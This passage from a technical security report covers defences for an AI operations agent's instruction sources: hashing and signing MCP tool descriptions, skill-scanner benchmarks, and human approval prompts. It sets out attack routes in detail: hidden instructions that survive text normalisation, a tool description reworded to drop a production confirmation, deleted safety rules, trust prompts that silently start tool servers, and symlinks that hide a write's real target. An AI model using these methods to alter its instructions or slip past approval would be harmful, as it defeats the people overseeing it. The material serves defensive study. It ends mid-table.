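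Formatting differences are the only cause of false positives here with a published count. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared stored hashes of about 18,500 tool server descriptions with the current text in the official MCP registry. The first comparison flagged 781 descriptions as changed, but 34 of these (4.4%) were false alarms, because the program that stored the hashes had stripped surrounding spaces before hashing and the program that checked them had not. The error affected roughly 0.2% of unchanged descriptions. *File Integrity Checking*, the documentation for agconf, a tool that manages instruction files, warns of the same problem with line endings, which Windows and Linux store differently.

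Normalising the text more heavily reduces these false alarms but can let tampering through, because the check cannot distinguish two texts with the same normalised form. If normalisation removes invisible characters, an attacker could add hidden instructions, as in the Rules File Backdoor, without breaking the signature. Sorting lines would be just as risky in an instruction file, because a later rule may override an earlier one. The safest arrangement is to give the model the normalised text, so that its input is exactly what the check covered.

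Some tool servers generate their descriptions each time they start, for instance to list the services currently running. A fingerprint of the full description then changes whenever the list does, which causes a false alarm. The developer can prevent this by moving the list into the tool's output, where it belongs because it is information rather than an instruction. Excluding the list from the fingerprint would also stop the false alarms, but it would leave unchecked text in a description that the model treats as trusted.

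### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA signs its own skills, but this is far from standard practice. NVIDIA observes that many registries can identify who uploaded a skill, but far fewer let a developer verify it cryptographically after download. Bhardwaj (2026) notes in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that OpenClaw's marketplace required neither review nor signing. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, produces lockfiles for skills but leaves signing to a later version. The paper also describes MCPShield, which keeps hashes of tool server configurations in `mcp.lock.json`.

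Tool servers have more proposed verification systems than working ones. *ETDI* (2025) explains that ordinary MCP clients miss changes to a tool's definition because they typically don't fetch and verify the full definition again after the user approves the tool, and nothing triggers a new approval while the tool's name stays the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, reports that clients still did not alert users to such changes. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes signed credentials that tool providers issue to agents. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes tying an agent's certificate to a hash of all its skills, so even a legitimate change to them would revoke the agent's access until it had a new certificate.

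Operators can already add their own change checks. In July 2025, Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* announced a test version of a wrapper that records a server's instructions and tool descriptions on first use and compares later versions against that record. DataStax's *mcp trust* describes a lockfile for tool definitions. The developer updates it after an intended change, and a reviewer can see exactly which definitions differ.

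In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) says signing and provenance records are largely absent from the MCP ecosystem, though he did not measure how common they are. His census of all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026 found that the registry does not store tool definitions, so nobody can use it to tell when a definition changed.

Instruction files don't seem to have a widely used signing scheme of their own. A team can require signed commits, but these cover only the repository, not a file that a program writes on the machine. agconf detects edits to a managed AGENTS.md with a hash stored inside the file. This catches a colleague's accidental edit, but an attacker who understands the format can change the file and recompute the hash. Forging a signature would require the private key.

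No published study appears to measure how often signature checks on instruction sources block legitimate updates or miss real attacks. The nearest figures measure how often registry entries change. Kraishan found that 41% of the 8,900 servers with several versions had at some point changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2% had moved to a different host. He presumes that most of the moves were routine. Bharti found that only 3.3% of servers changed their registry description within 30 days. The results are compatible because Kraishan counted more kinds of change, over periods of up to eleven months, and excluded servers with only one version. Neither study covers the tool descriptions that the model reads, so operators have to use their own servers to estimate how often those descriptions change.

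### A changed description on the restart server

Suppose the operator approved this description on the in-house restart server: "Restarts a named service; ask the user first if it is in production." Later, the server returns "Restarts a named service, including in production." The platform team signs its releases and the operator keeps a lockfile, but the harness verifies the signature and the lockfile only at installation. Each time the harness loads a description, it compares the description's fingerprint with that of the approved version.

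The table shows how each check would respond to this change, and to two other changes the server might make.

| What happened | Signature on the release | Lockfile | Fingerprint of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team reworded the description in a new release | Passes | Holds the release for approval | Flags it if the release is installed |
| An attacker published the new wording with the team's stolen key | Passes | Holds the release for approval | Flags it if the release is installed |
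| An attacker edited the installed server | Misses it | Misses it | Flags it |
| The team's code adds today's date to the description | Passes | Passes once someone has approved the release | Flags it every day |
| An attacker altered the installed code but not the description | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The first two rows are identical, though only one is an attack, so someone has to read the new wording and ask the platform team whether it meant to remove the question about production. According to trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a practitioner's blog post, many false alarms come from ordinary package updates that reword a few descriptions. A description that changes without a new version number, as in the third row, is therefore more suspicious. A new release can still be an attack, because an attacker with the team's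 key can publish one.

The restart server has about two legitimate updates a month. If half of them reword a description, the fingerprint raises about 12 false alarms a year, which is few enough to accept for a tool that can restart every service. If the description included the current date, the fingerprint would raise at least one false alarm every day the agent runs, and staff would soon stop reading them.

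While someone investigates, the lockfile keeps the old release running with its old description, so the agent can still restart services. If an outside publisher hosted the server, the operator would have no old release to run. The harness would have to withhold the tool, because showing the model the approved description would not restore the code that went with it.

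## Scanning instructions for malicious content

A fingerprint can reveal that the restart server's description has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the new wording is harmful. A content scanner automates that decision. Because it examines the text itself, it could also stop a skill that was malicious when first installed, which a baseline comparison cannot do and a signature check rarely does. However, it makes many more mistakes than a hash comparison. When Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on the same collection of skills, the scanners caught between 7% and 95% of the malicious ones, depending on the scanner and the language model behind it.

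### How a scanner reaches a verdict

Most scanners first flag suspicious passages, called findings, and grade the severity of each, typically as low, medium, high or critical. They then apply a rule to the findings to decide whether to block the skill. A scanner can detect an attack and still pass the skill if it grades the finding too low to trigger the rule.

*Rule-based scanners* compare a skill's text and scripts with a fixed list of patterns. A pattern might be a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it, or the words "ignore" and "instructions" close together. ClawHub runs a rule-based scanner that labels each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Yang and colleagues counted only "malicious" as a block. Another rule-based scanner, skillscan-security, gives each finding a confidence score and ignores those below 0.75. It blocks a skill if any remaining finding matches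 a blocking rule or if the remaining findings' combined score reaches 70.

*Scanners that add a language model* differ in whether the model can remove findings made by pattern matching. Cisco's skill-scanner sends the skill's contents to the model in a single prompt and merges the model's findings with its own. The model can add a finding or raise its severity but cannot remove one, and any high or critical finding blocks the skill. In NVIDIA's skillspector, the model can also discard findings. Three model-based analysers check each file for particular problems, such as a mismatch between the skill's description and its behaviour. The model then reviews every finding, including those from pattern matching, and keeps only the ones it confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6. The scanner adds up the severity scores of those findings, increases the total if the skill contains executable scripts,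 and blocks the skill if the total reaches a threshold.

Pattern matching can also limit what the model reads, which saves time and money. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that first searches each file for 530 patterns. Files with no match pass without further review. For the rest, the model sees only the text around each match, up to 500 characters on either side. The scanner blocks a skill if the model calls it malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7. If the model calls it suspicious, the scanner either holds it for human review or issues a warning, depending on the confidence. In the test, 67% of files never reached the model, and the average check took less than a second.

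The weakness of this arrangement is that a passage matching no pattern is never checked further. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) replaces the patterns with a very small language model. The method ranks passages using the model's attention, internal weights that indicate how much it draws on each part of a text, and passes the highest-ranking ones to a larger model. On 21 skills containing injected instructions, the ten highest-ranking passages included the injected one 95% of the time, compared with 86% for a keyword search.

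*Agent-based reviewers* let a model open files, search them and follow up on what it finds. In Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, an agent collects background on the skill, compares its stated purpose with its code, and then reviews its own findings to remove false alarms. The tool subtracts a penalty from 100 for each remaining finding but gives no final verdict, so Yang and colleagues treated a score of 60 or below as a block. One high-severity finding or two medium ones are enough to reach that score. The other agent-based reviewer they tested, skill-vetter, is itself a skill that gives a coding agent a checklist for inspecting other skills. The agent decides whether to recommend installation, and there is no numerical threshold to adjust.

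All of these scanners judge a skill without running it. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also runs the skill. A coding agent follows the skill's procedures in an isolated environment for up to five minutes, using dummy data. It skips dangerous steps and records them, while monitoring software logs commands, file changes and network traffic. Other agents then weigh this record together with the skill's text and the results of a pattern search.

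### Six scanners on the same skills

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, four of which public skill hubs use, on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. (The total is 1,477, but the paper's abstract gives 1,147, apparently by mistake.) Two of the datasets came from public registries, and researchers had constructed the attacks in the other five.

The researchers rechecked the labels of the registry skills by hand and excluded those that were risky but not malicious and those whose intent was unclear. These borderline cases are probably the hardest to judge, so an operator who scans everything should expect more disputed verdicts than the results suggest.

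The table gives recall, then the false positive rate. Both exclude scans that failed to finish, of which skillscan-security had 53 and the others very few.

| Scanner | Rules only | With Qwen3.6 | With DeepSeek-V4 | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | 7.4% / 0% | – | – | – |
| skillscan-security | 85.1% / 50.4% | – | – | – |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | 36.1% / 12.0% | 95.1% / 17.8% | 94.1% / 17.6% | 88.1% / 16.6% |
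| skillspector (NVIDIA) | 52.0% / 17.3% | 68.7% / 7.0% | 85.8% / 10.3% | 94.2% / 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | – | 87.5% / 13.6% | 79.8% / 7.3% | 86.1% / 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | – | 93.0% / 6.3% | 92.4% / 7.1% | 94.6% / 30.8% |

ClawHub's own engine never blocked a benign skill, but it caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones. skillscan-security caught most of the malicious skills but also flagged half of the benign ones. Two scanners, skill-scanner and skillspector, could run with or without a model, and adding one improved recall in both. In skill-scanner the model cannot remove findings, so the false positive rate could only rise. In skillspector, where it can, the rate fell with two of the models, which discarded more false alarms than they added, and rose with the third.

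The best balance came from skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, which missed 62 malicious skills and flagged 37 benign ones. If the operations agent's twelve skill updates a month resembled the skills in the test, that combination would raise about nine false alarms a year, compared with about 26 for skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 and about 44 for skill-vetter with GPT-5.4. Because few real updates are malicious, most alarms would be false even at the lowest of these rates.

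The pooled figures also hide large differences between datasets. The attacks in the OASB dataset are mostly written in ordinary language rather than code. Skill-scanner caught 7.5% of them with rules alone and 96.8% with Qwen3.6 added. AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 also caught 96.8% of the OASB attacks, but the same combination caught only 9.5% of the malicious skills in MalWild, a dataset of skills from public registries. In general, scores were lower and less consistent on the registry skills than on the constructed ones. The benign skills in MalWild were an unusually hard test, because the dataset had originally labelled all 34 of them malicious.

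### Why scanners flag harmless skills

To find out why scanners blocked benign skills, Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 of the findings behind those decisions. Five causes account for 87% of them:

- *Access to credentials or local files (36%).* A skill called clawcall makes phone calls through an online service. A scanner blocked it for sending its access key to the service that had issued the key, which is how such services normally identify a customer.
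- *Code that an attacker might exploit (19%).* Most of this code handled only local input or did not do what the scanner supposed. For example, skillscan-security mistook an ordinary JavaScript function declaration for code that runs text as a program.
- *A mismatch between description and behaviour (12%).* One skill had declared that it would use the command shell to run Python. The rule in skill-scanner looked for an exact tool name, so it reported the access as undeclared.
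- *Text that reads like an order (10%).* The line "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3" moved a routine process along, but a scanner took it for an attempt to bypass permission checks.
- *Installation commands (9%).* NVIDIA's skillspector flagged the official command for installing SDKMAN, a common developer tool, because someone could in theory compromise the download site.

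Most of the remaining findings came from incomplete scans, from a model's own safety policies, or from outdated or unpinned dependencies.

Several of these causes are routine in an operations agent's instructions. A deployment skill has to handle credentials and install software, and instruction files consist largely of orders, so an operations team may see more false positives than the average in the table. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *SkillsMetric*, which scored 138,133 public skills for risk. Most of the highest-scoring skills they inspected were legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners, that need dangerous-looking commands to do their job.

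Findings of this kind also help explain why skillspector warns against so many skills on ClawHub. The hub publishes the scanner's results, and Yang and colleagues collected 84,560 of them. Skillspector had advised against installing 45.8% of the skills. Malicious skills are unlikely to account for that share. Even if skillspector flagged skills at the highest rates it showed in the test, about a third of the hub would have to be malicious to produce this many warnings, whereas Koi Security's audit in February found 12%.

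A more likely explanation is how skillspector calculates its score. It found at least one problem of low severity or above in 91.4% of the skills. Because it adds findings together and increases the total for skills with scripts, several ordinary features can combine to reach the threshold. Some of its rules also look for weaknesses rather than attacks. In the test, about 40% of the findings behind the false positives in its model-assisted mode concerned a mismatch between description and behaviour, often only overstated features or a missing permission field. These may be fair criticisms of quality, but an operator who took the recommendation to mean that a skill was malicious would reject nearly half the hub.

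### Why scanners pass malicious skills

Rule-based scanners miss attacks mostly because no rule matches them. One skill in the test, evilweather, answered weather questions but also added an attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the machine. The rules in skill-scanner did not cover that change, though skillspector's did. Rules do even worse when the attack is a plain sentence. A skill supposedly for recovering lost bitcoin contained a request for the user to download and run a helper program, but no command for a pattern to match.

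When a scanner that uses a language model misses an attack, it has usually found the malicious content but failed to block it. Yang and colleagues traced between 64% and 90% of misses, depending on the scanner, to a finding that the scanner had graded too low or dismissed on review. The agent running skill-vetter had identified the malicious part in 151 of its 177 misses. In 92 of them, it dismissed the danger because the skill contained no executable code, although an agent that follows written instructions can carry out an attack without any. In another case, it found a hook in a skill called project-init that downloaded and ran unverified code, advised the user to remove the hook or check the code, and then let the installation go ahead.

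Reviewers also gave weight to an instruction source's usual authority. AI-Infra-Guard found a suspicious instruction in a skill called infrastructure-monitoring but dropped the finding on the grounds that a skill's main file contains trusted instructions. The scan was supposed to establish whether the file deserved that trust. Etteib and colleagues report the same weakness in their own detector. In most of its misses, the small model had identified the injected passage, but the larger model then cleared it.

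A stricter blocking rule would catch some of these attacks, but many findings are also common in benign skills. For example, skillscan-security reported undeclared network access in 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. If that finding alone blocked a skill, the scanner would reject at least 29% of benign skills.

Chen, Ji and colleagues report the most worrying result for an agent that can change servers. Their scanner, which uses no language model, caught 93% of skills that sent data out but none of the 11 that destroyed files or permissions on the host machine. Those skills used ordinary deletion and permission commands, which also appear in legitimate clean-up scripts. Whether such a command is harmful depends on what it deletes and whether anyone wanted it deleted. The sample is small, but the same problem would apply to an instruction that shuts down the wrong service.

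Better instructions can reduce some errors. Yang and colleagues added two passages to skill-vetter's checklist. One told the agent not to dismiss an attack it had already identified, for instance because the harm would come later. The other described legitimate behaviour that should not count against a skill. They ran the old and new checklists three times each on 150 benign and 150 malicious skills that they had not used before. With GPT-5.4, average false positives fell from 66 to 9, and average missed attacks fell from 11 to 6. On a separate benchmark that they had not used in their analysis, GPT-5.4 missed 32 of 154 malicious skills, down from 52, but Qwen3.6 missed 114, up from 109.

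### What changes with the underlying model

Changing a scanner's model can greatly change its results, and in tests by Yang and colleagues, a more expensive model did not reliably improve them. Switching skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised its recall by less than two percentage points, but raised its false positive rate from 6.3% to 30.8% and its average cost per skill from about a tenth of a cent to 51 cents. The same switch raised skillspector's recall from 68.7% to 94.2% and its false positive rate from 7.0% to 22.2%. With skill-scanner, GPT-5.4 had the lowest recall of the three models.

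A small model can be a poor choice. Truong-Le and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner with Qwen3:8B, which fits on a single ordinary graphics card, and used the scanner's own verdict. The scanner caught 85% of malicious skills and flagged 67% of benign ones. In the larger test, the same scanner with Qwen3.6 caught 95.1% and flagged 17.8%. The samples and scanner versions also differed, so the model may not account for the whole gap.

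If a vendor replaces the model behind a hosted scanner, the rates of false positives and missed tampering may both change, even if the operator's settings stay the same. The operator should therefore record which model produced each verdict and treat a new model as a new scanner.

The same model can give different verdicts on the same skill because language models choose their words partly at random. Yang and colleagues scanned every skill three times with Qwen3.6. On the MalWild skills, skillspector gave conflicting verdicts for 57.4%, AI-Infra-Guard for 64.3%, and skill-scanner for 16.3%. Skill-scanner's rate was no more than 6.3% on any other dataset. Overall accuracy varied much less between runs, since many of the changes cancelled out. But stable overall accuracy does not make the verdict on a particular skill reliable, and a clean second scan is not a good reason to dismiss an earlier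 alarm about the same text.

### Why other studies report different rates

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these test collections for *MalSkillBench*. A language model generated most of its malicious skills by inserting known kinds of attack into templates based on real skills. The researchers kept only the generated skills that produced evidence of the attack when run in an isolated environment. They tested nine skill scanners in 12 configurations. The best scored 88.6% on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

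The table compares their study with four in which researchers tested a scanner of their own.

| Study | Design of the scanner | Malicious and benign sample | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, MalSkillBench | Nine scanners by other developers, with and without models | 3,944 (mostly generated) and 4,000 (real) | 98.4% on malicious code for the strongest scanner, far lower on injected instructions | Up to 99.5% for tools designed for other purposes |
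| Yang, Fu and colleagues, SkillGate | Patterns choose the text, a model judges it | 150 (constructed) and 1,500 (real) | 76.9% | 1.1% |
| Chen, Ji and colleagues, SkillsMetric | Risk score without a model | 266 (constructed) and 2,000 (real) | 62.4% | About 4.8%, calculated from the share of correct alarms |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Patterns, a trial run and model-based reviewers | 80 and 60 (both mixed) | 85% | 8% |
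| Bhardwaj, SkillFortify | Patterns and formal analysis without a model | 270 and 270 (all generated) | 92.6% | 0% |

The studies use different benign skills, malicious skills and thresholds, so an operator cannot simply pick the row with the best numbers.

Scanners are less likely to wrongly flag generated benign skills than real ones. The benign half of SkillFortify's benchmark contains simple, program-generated skills with no suspicious features. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real skills, which routinely run programs and contact the network, would be a harder test. In the SkillGate study, an existing scanner called ClawVet flagged 50.4% of the 1,500 benign skills, which shows the risk of false positives.

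Real samples can also give unreliable false-positive rates. The 4,000 benign skills in MalSkillBench are ClawHub's most downloaded, and they had already passed the hub's screening, so the collection may leave out legitimate skills that scanners tend to flag. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 300 benign skills for development and testing but did not independently check the 200 that came from a public list. Their final test produced five false positives among only 60 benign skills, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 18%.

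The choice of malicious skills can change the results even more. MalSkillBench includes 703 malicious skills from public registries, but two accounts had published 81% of them, and most used the same trick of demanding a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal's recall was 66 points higher on those skills alone, enough to move it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. A scanner that recognises one campaign can therefore look excellent on real attacks. Yang and colleagues later removed the duplicates, which left 193 skills. On the generated attacks, Guo and colleagues found that the strongest skill scanner caught nearly all malicious code but did much worse on instructions meant to manipulate the agent, which are the main concern for a file such as AGENTS.md.

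Tools designed for other purposes worked poorly on skills. Guo and colleagues also tried scanners for malicious software packages and defences against hostile text in web pages, and one flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 benign skills. In the study by Truong-Le and colleagues, a large collection of general malware rules raised an average of 106 alerts per benign skill and 60 per malicious one, so using alert counts to identify malicious skills would have been misleading.

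Thresholds account for some of the widest gaps. Truong-Le and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner without a model and counted any alert, whatever its severity, as a block. It caught 91% of malicious skills and flagged 55% of benign ones. In the comparison of six scanners, which counted only high or critical findings, Cisco's rules caught 36.1% of malicious skills and flagged 12.0% of benign ones. The samples differ here too, but a looser threshold would be expected to raise both rates.

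SkillsMetric sets its threshold from the scores of real skills. On its scale of 0 to 100, 95% of public skills score below 17, so a threshold of 25 flags only 1.75% of them. That keeps the workload small, but the scanner misses more than a third of attacks.

SkillGate appears to reflect a similar choice. Its test collection seems to be one of the seven that Yang and colleagues used, since the name, size and number of malicious skills all match. On their sample from that collection, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 caught 97.3% of the malicious skills and, judging from its published scores, flagged about 5% of benign ones. SkillGate caught 76.9% and flagged 1.1%. An operator might reasonably prefer either, depending on how many alarms the team can review.

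Developers who test their own scanner may also tune it, even unintentionally, to the kind of attack in the test. Truong-Le and colleagues guarded against this by fixing every threshold on 560 skills before using the final 140. Bhardwaj created both the scanner and the benchmark, but reports that one of the scanner's main techniques, tracing how data moves through a skill, caught nothing that pattern matching had missed.

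A threshold that works in the laboratory may not work elsewhere. Etteib and colleagues chose one that produced no false positives on their calibration skills, then scanned about 134,000 public skills. They checked 359 flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 131 were malicious and another 80 were offensive security tools. Recall can fall just as sharply. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 caught 93.0% of malicious skills in the larger test but only about 29% in Yang and colleagues' held-out benchmark. Attackers who adapt to a scanner will lower its recall further.

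The design that tried out each skill shows most clearly what improves a scanner, because Truong-Le and colleagues varied the evidence but kept the reviewing agents the same. With only the skill's text, the agents caught 68% of malicious skills and flagged 35% of benign ones. Adding the record of the trial run raised recall to 79% and cut false positives to 8%. Adding the pattern search too raised recall to 85% at the same false positive rate. The pattern search without the trial run made the agents too cautious about blocking, and recall fell to 35%. For the operations agent, a trial run would need copies of the servers, since a skill that restarts services does little in an empty environment.

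### Small edits to a team's own files

All of these studies tested whole skills, as an operator would before installing them. A team that maintains its own AGENTS.md already trusts the file and instead needs to know whether a small, recent change to it is harmful.

The closest evidence on tampering with an approved source comes from Skill-Inject, one of the datasets in the comparison of six scanners. Skill-Inject supplies 20 real skills and a list of malicious instructions, with the points at which to insert them. Yang and colleagues used these to make 100 altered skills, 33 of which also included a helper script. Most of each file was legitimate, as it would be after tampering with an approved source. ClawHub's engine and the rules in skill-scanner caught none of the 100, the rules in skillspector caught 15, and skillscan-security caught 77. Scanners using a language model caught 65% to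 95%, depending on the scanner and the model.

These figures suggest that a model is necessary for this job, at least when the inserted text contains no obvious command. They are less informative about false positives, because the benign half of the dataset consists of only the 20 original skills. The scores Yang and colleagues published imply that skill-vetter flagged one of these with Qwen3.6 and four with GPT-5.4, and each flagged skill adds five percentage points to the false positive rate. More importantly, the dataset contains no benign edits, such as a colleague correcting a command or adding a new server, so it cannot show how often a scanner would flag them.

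An average false positive rate from a collection of unrelated skills would also be a poor guide to how many false alarms the team would see on a file it scans repeatedly. If the operations agent's instruction file mentions credentials and restarts, a scanner may flag it after every edit, whatever the edit was. At four edits a month, the team would see about 48 false alarms a year if the file's usual content triggers the scanner, and almost none otherwise.

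One remedy is to scan the old and new versions and report only new findings, but this would be less reliable with a scanner whose verdicts vary between runs. Over three runs on the Skill-Inject skills with Qwen3.6, skillspector changed its verdict on 39.2% of the skills and skill-vetter on 5.0%. A comparison using skillspector would therefore often report a difference that the edit had not caused.

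Deletions are even harder to detect. If an attacker removes the line "Never rotate API keys without notifying the security channel," everything left in the file is harmless, so a scanner that reads only the new version has nothing to find. The changed description on the restart server is nearly as hard to catch. "Restarts a named service, including in production" mentions no credential, download or outside address, and it accurately describes what the tool can do. The change is harmful because it drops the instruction to ask the user first. To notice that, a model or a person needs to compare the new text with the approved version and know something about why the rule was there.

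Changes to saved memory are mostly additions, so a scanner usually has new text to check. None of these studies tested scanners on memory notes, which are much shorter than skills and rarely include scripts, so the false positive rate on them could be considerably higher or lower.

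## Having a person approve changes

The main argument for having a person approve changes is that people can have context that scanners rarely have. An engineer who knows why the restart server requires confirmation before touching production can see the problem with a new description that drops the requirement. But people judge poorly when the screen leaves out information they need or when they have already answered dozens of similar requests. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands.

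### Three forms of approval

A *trust prompt* takes the least effort. It appears when someone opens a project folder in an agent, and one keypress accepts everything in the folder, including its instruction files, settings, tool servers and start-up commands. The user typically sees the folder's name and a general question about trust. To decide well, they would need to see which servers and hooks are about to start, the full command behind each one, any permissions the project grants itself, and the text of the instruction files with hidden characters made visible. If they had opened the folder before, they would also need to see what has changed since.

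An *edit prompt* appears each time the agent tries to make a sensitive change, such as writing to a settings file. The user sees a file name or a command, and sometimes the proposed text. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most prompts in released products show a raw command on one line. The user also needs to see the file's real location, the old text beside the new, and a warning if the agent will later load that file as instructions. The reason for the edit matters too, because Forever Security's planted file presented a malicious settings change as routine company setup.

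*Owner review* takes the most effort. The team assigns each instruction source to a named person, who must read a proposed change before anyone can merge it. The owner sees which account proposed the change and a *diff*, which shows the lines added and removed since the approved version. An owner would notice if the rule about rotating API keys had been deleted, and would probably remember why the team wrote it. The owner should read the raw text, because a rendered page hides HTML comments. New permissions, commands and web addresses should appear separately at the top, because a one-word change to a settings file is easy to overlook in a long diff.

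Owner review covers only what the team keeps in version control. It misses saved memory, personal settings, and any tool descriptions the team hasn't recorded in a file. The review rule must also require approval from a person other than the author, because the operations agent can merge changes to its own instruction file and could otherwise accept its own edits.

### What four trust prompts showed

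In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI compared the trust prompts of four command-line agents. Its report, *TrustFall*, says that in all four, a project's files could define a tool server and approve it in advance. The server started as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt, before the model had done anything. It ran with all the user's permissions, so it could read login keys and the source code of other projects.

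| Tool | Does the prompt mention tool servers? | Does it list each server? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt warned that a project file could run code, and it had an option to open the folder with the tool servers turned off. The newer prompt is less informative. It has the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a statement that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", although a tool server can reach files well outside the folder.

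Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks it undertakes to prevent. In its view, a user who accepts the prompt consents to the project's whole configuration, including its tool servers. Anthropic had already fixed the flaw Check Point found, which let a server start before the prompt appeared, but it considers it intended behaviour for a server to start after the prompt. Version 2.1.129 still worked this way at publication.

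Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that people cannot consent to programs the dialog doesn't mention. It also points to an inconsistency. If a project's settings would turn off permission checks, Claude Code shows a separate red warning with "No, exit" as the default, but it shows no such warning if the settings approve the project's own tool servers. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence for one of them.

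Anthropic's rule settles who is responsible, but it doesn't help a user recognise a dangerous folder. Knowing the publisher may not help either. The Hacker News reports that a worm called Miasma planted agent configuration files in a Microsoft Azure repository, so that its code ran when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 affected Microsoft repositories. Many developers would reasonably have accepted a trust prompt for a Microsoft project. An operator should therefore treat an accepted prompt as very weak evidence that anyone inspected the folder.

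Automated build servers show no approval prompt, because nobody is at a terminal to answer it. Anthropic's official GitHub action runs Claude Code this way and turns on the project's tool servers automatically. In Adversa AI's demonstration, a project file made the build machine send out its environment variables, where teams often keep credentials. If the pipeline runs on pull requests from strangers, any of them can supply such a file. Owner review then comes too late, because the build runs before anyone merges the change.

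Adversa AI advises teams to run the agent only on branches that someone has reviewed, and to keep production credentials off any machine that runs it on unreviewed code. It also recommends an automatic test that fails any pull request changing the tool server file, so that a person has to look at the change.

A company can close much of this gap on developers' machines. Claude Code's centrally managed settings override a project's own, so an administrator can permit only named servers. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Adversa AI's technology chief says Adversa hasn't often seen organisations configure these settings securely.

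### Dialogs that named the wrong file

An edit prompt covers only one change, so it should be easier to judge than a trust prompt. In July 2026, the cloud security company Wiz showed that the prompt could describe the wrong change. Its report *GhostApproval* describes tests of six coding assistants on projects containing a symbolic link, a file name that points to another file elsewhere on the disk. When an assistant wrote to the link, it changed the other file, which could control who could log in to the machine. Several prompts showed only the link's harmless name, so the user appeared to be approving a small edit to a project setting.

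In Claude Code, the approval dialog mentioned only `project_settings.json`, a link to a shell configuration file, even though the model's reasoning had identified the actual target. Cursor and Google's Antigravity also displayed the link's name. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote to the disk before showing their approval buttons, so rejecting a change could only undo it. Augment did not ask for approval.

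| Tool | Status when Wiz published on 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Fixed in May |
| Augment | Report acknowledged, no fix released |
| Windsurf | Report acknowledged, no fix released |
| Claude Code | Report rejected, but current versions warn the user |

Anyone using Augment or Windsurf should confirm that a later version fixes the problem before opening an unfamiliar project.

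Anthropic told Wiz that the case "falls outside our current threat model", because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz countered that approval means little when the dialog hides the real destination, though it did not claim to settle where a vendor's responsibility ends.

It is also unclear when the warning was added. Anthropic said on 7 July that it had added a symbolic link warning in version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, for its Claude Code finding, and neither company has explained the discrepancy. Wiz agrees that versions from 2.1.173 onwards identify the real file and warn before writing to a sensitive one.

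Anthropic's position on who should vet a folder is reasonable. Wiz has the stronger case on the design of the dialog, since nobody can judge a write without knowing where it will go. Anthropic's decision to add a warning suggests that little disagreement remains on that point. Wiz recommends that an assistant work out the real destination before asking for approval, clearly mark any write outside the project, and write nothing to disk until the user approves.

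The Hacker News notes that Adversa AI reported in May that six agents had the same weakness. Adversa AI also describes an installation dialog in Cursor in which part of the command scrolled out of view before the user approved it.

### How often people approve, and what they miss

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of Claude Code permission prompts that people accept at 93% earlier in 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. These figures don't prove that people are careless, because if one request in 1,000 were malicious, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. Measuring what people miss requires planting harmful requests and counting how many are refused.

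Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid participants who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 participants refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

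The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at their jobs. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who clicked fastest may also have seen the most prompts. Anthropic also had a stake in the results, which it published to support making its classifier the default.

Two smaller experiments found much better judgement. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules. The volunteers were split evenly across four displays. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people with no software background as they supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's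 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. The table gives the reviewers' recall in the first column of figures and their false positive rate in the second.

| Experiment and display | Harmful or excessive requests refused | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
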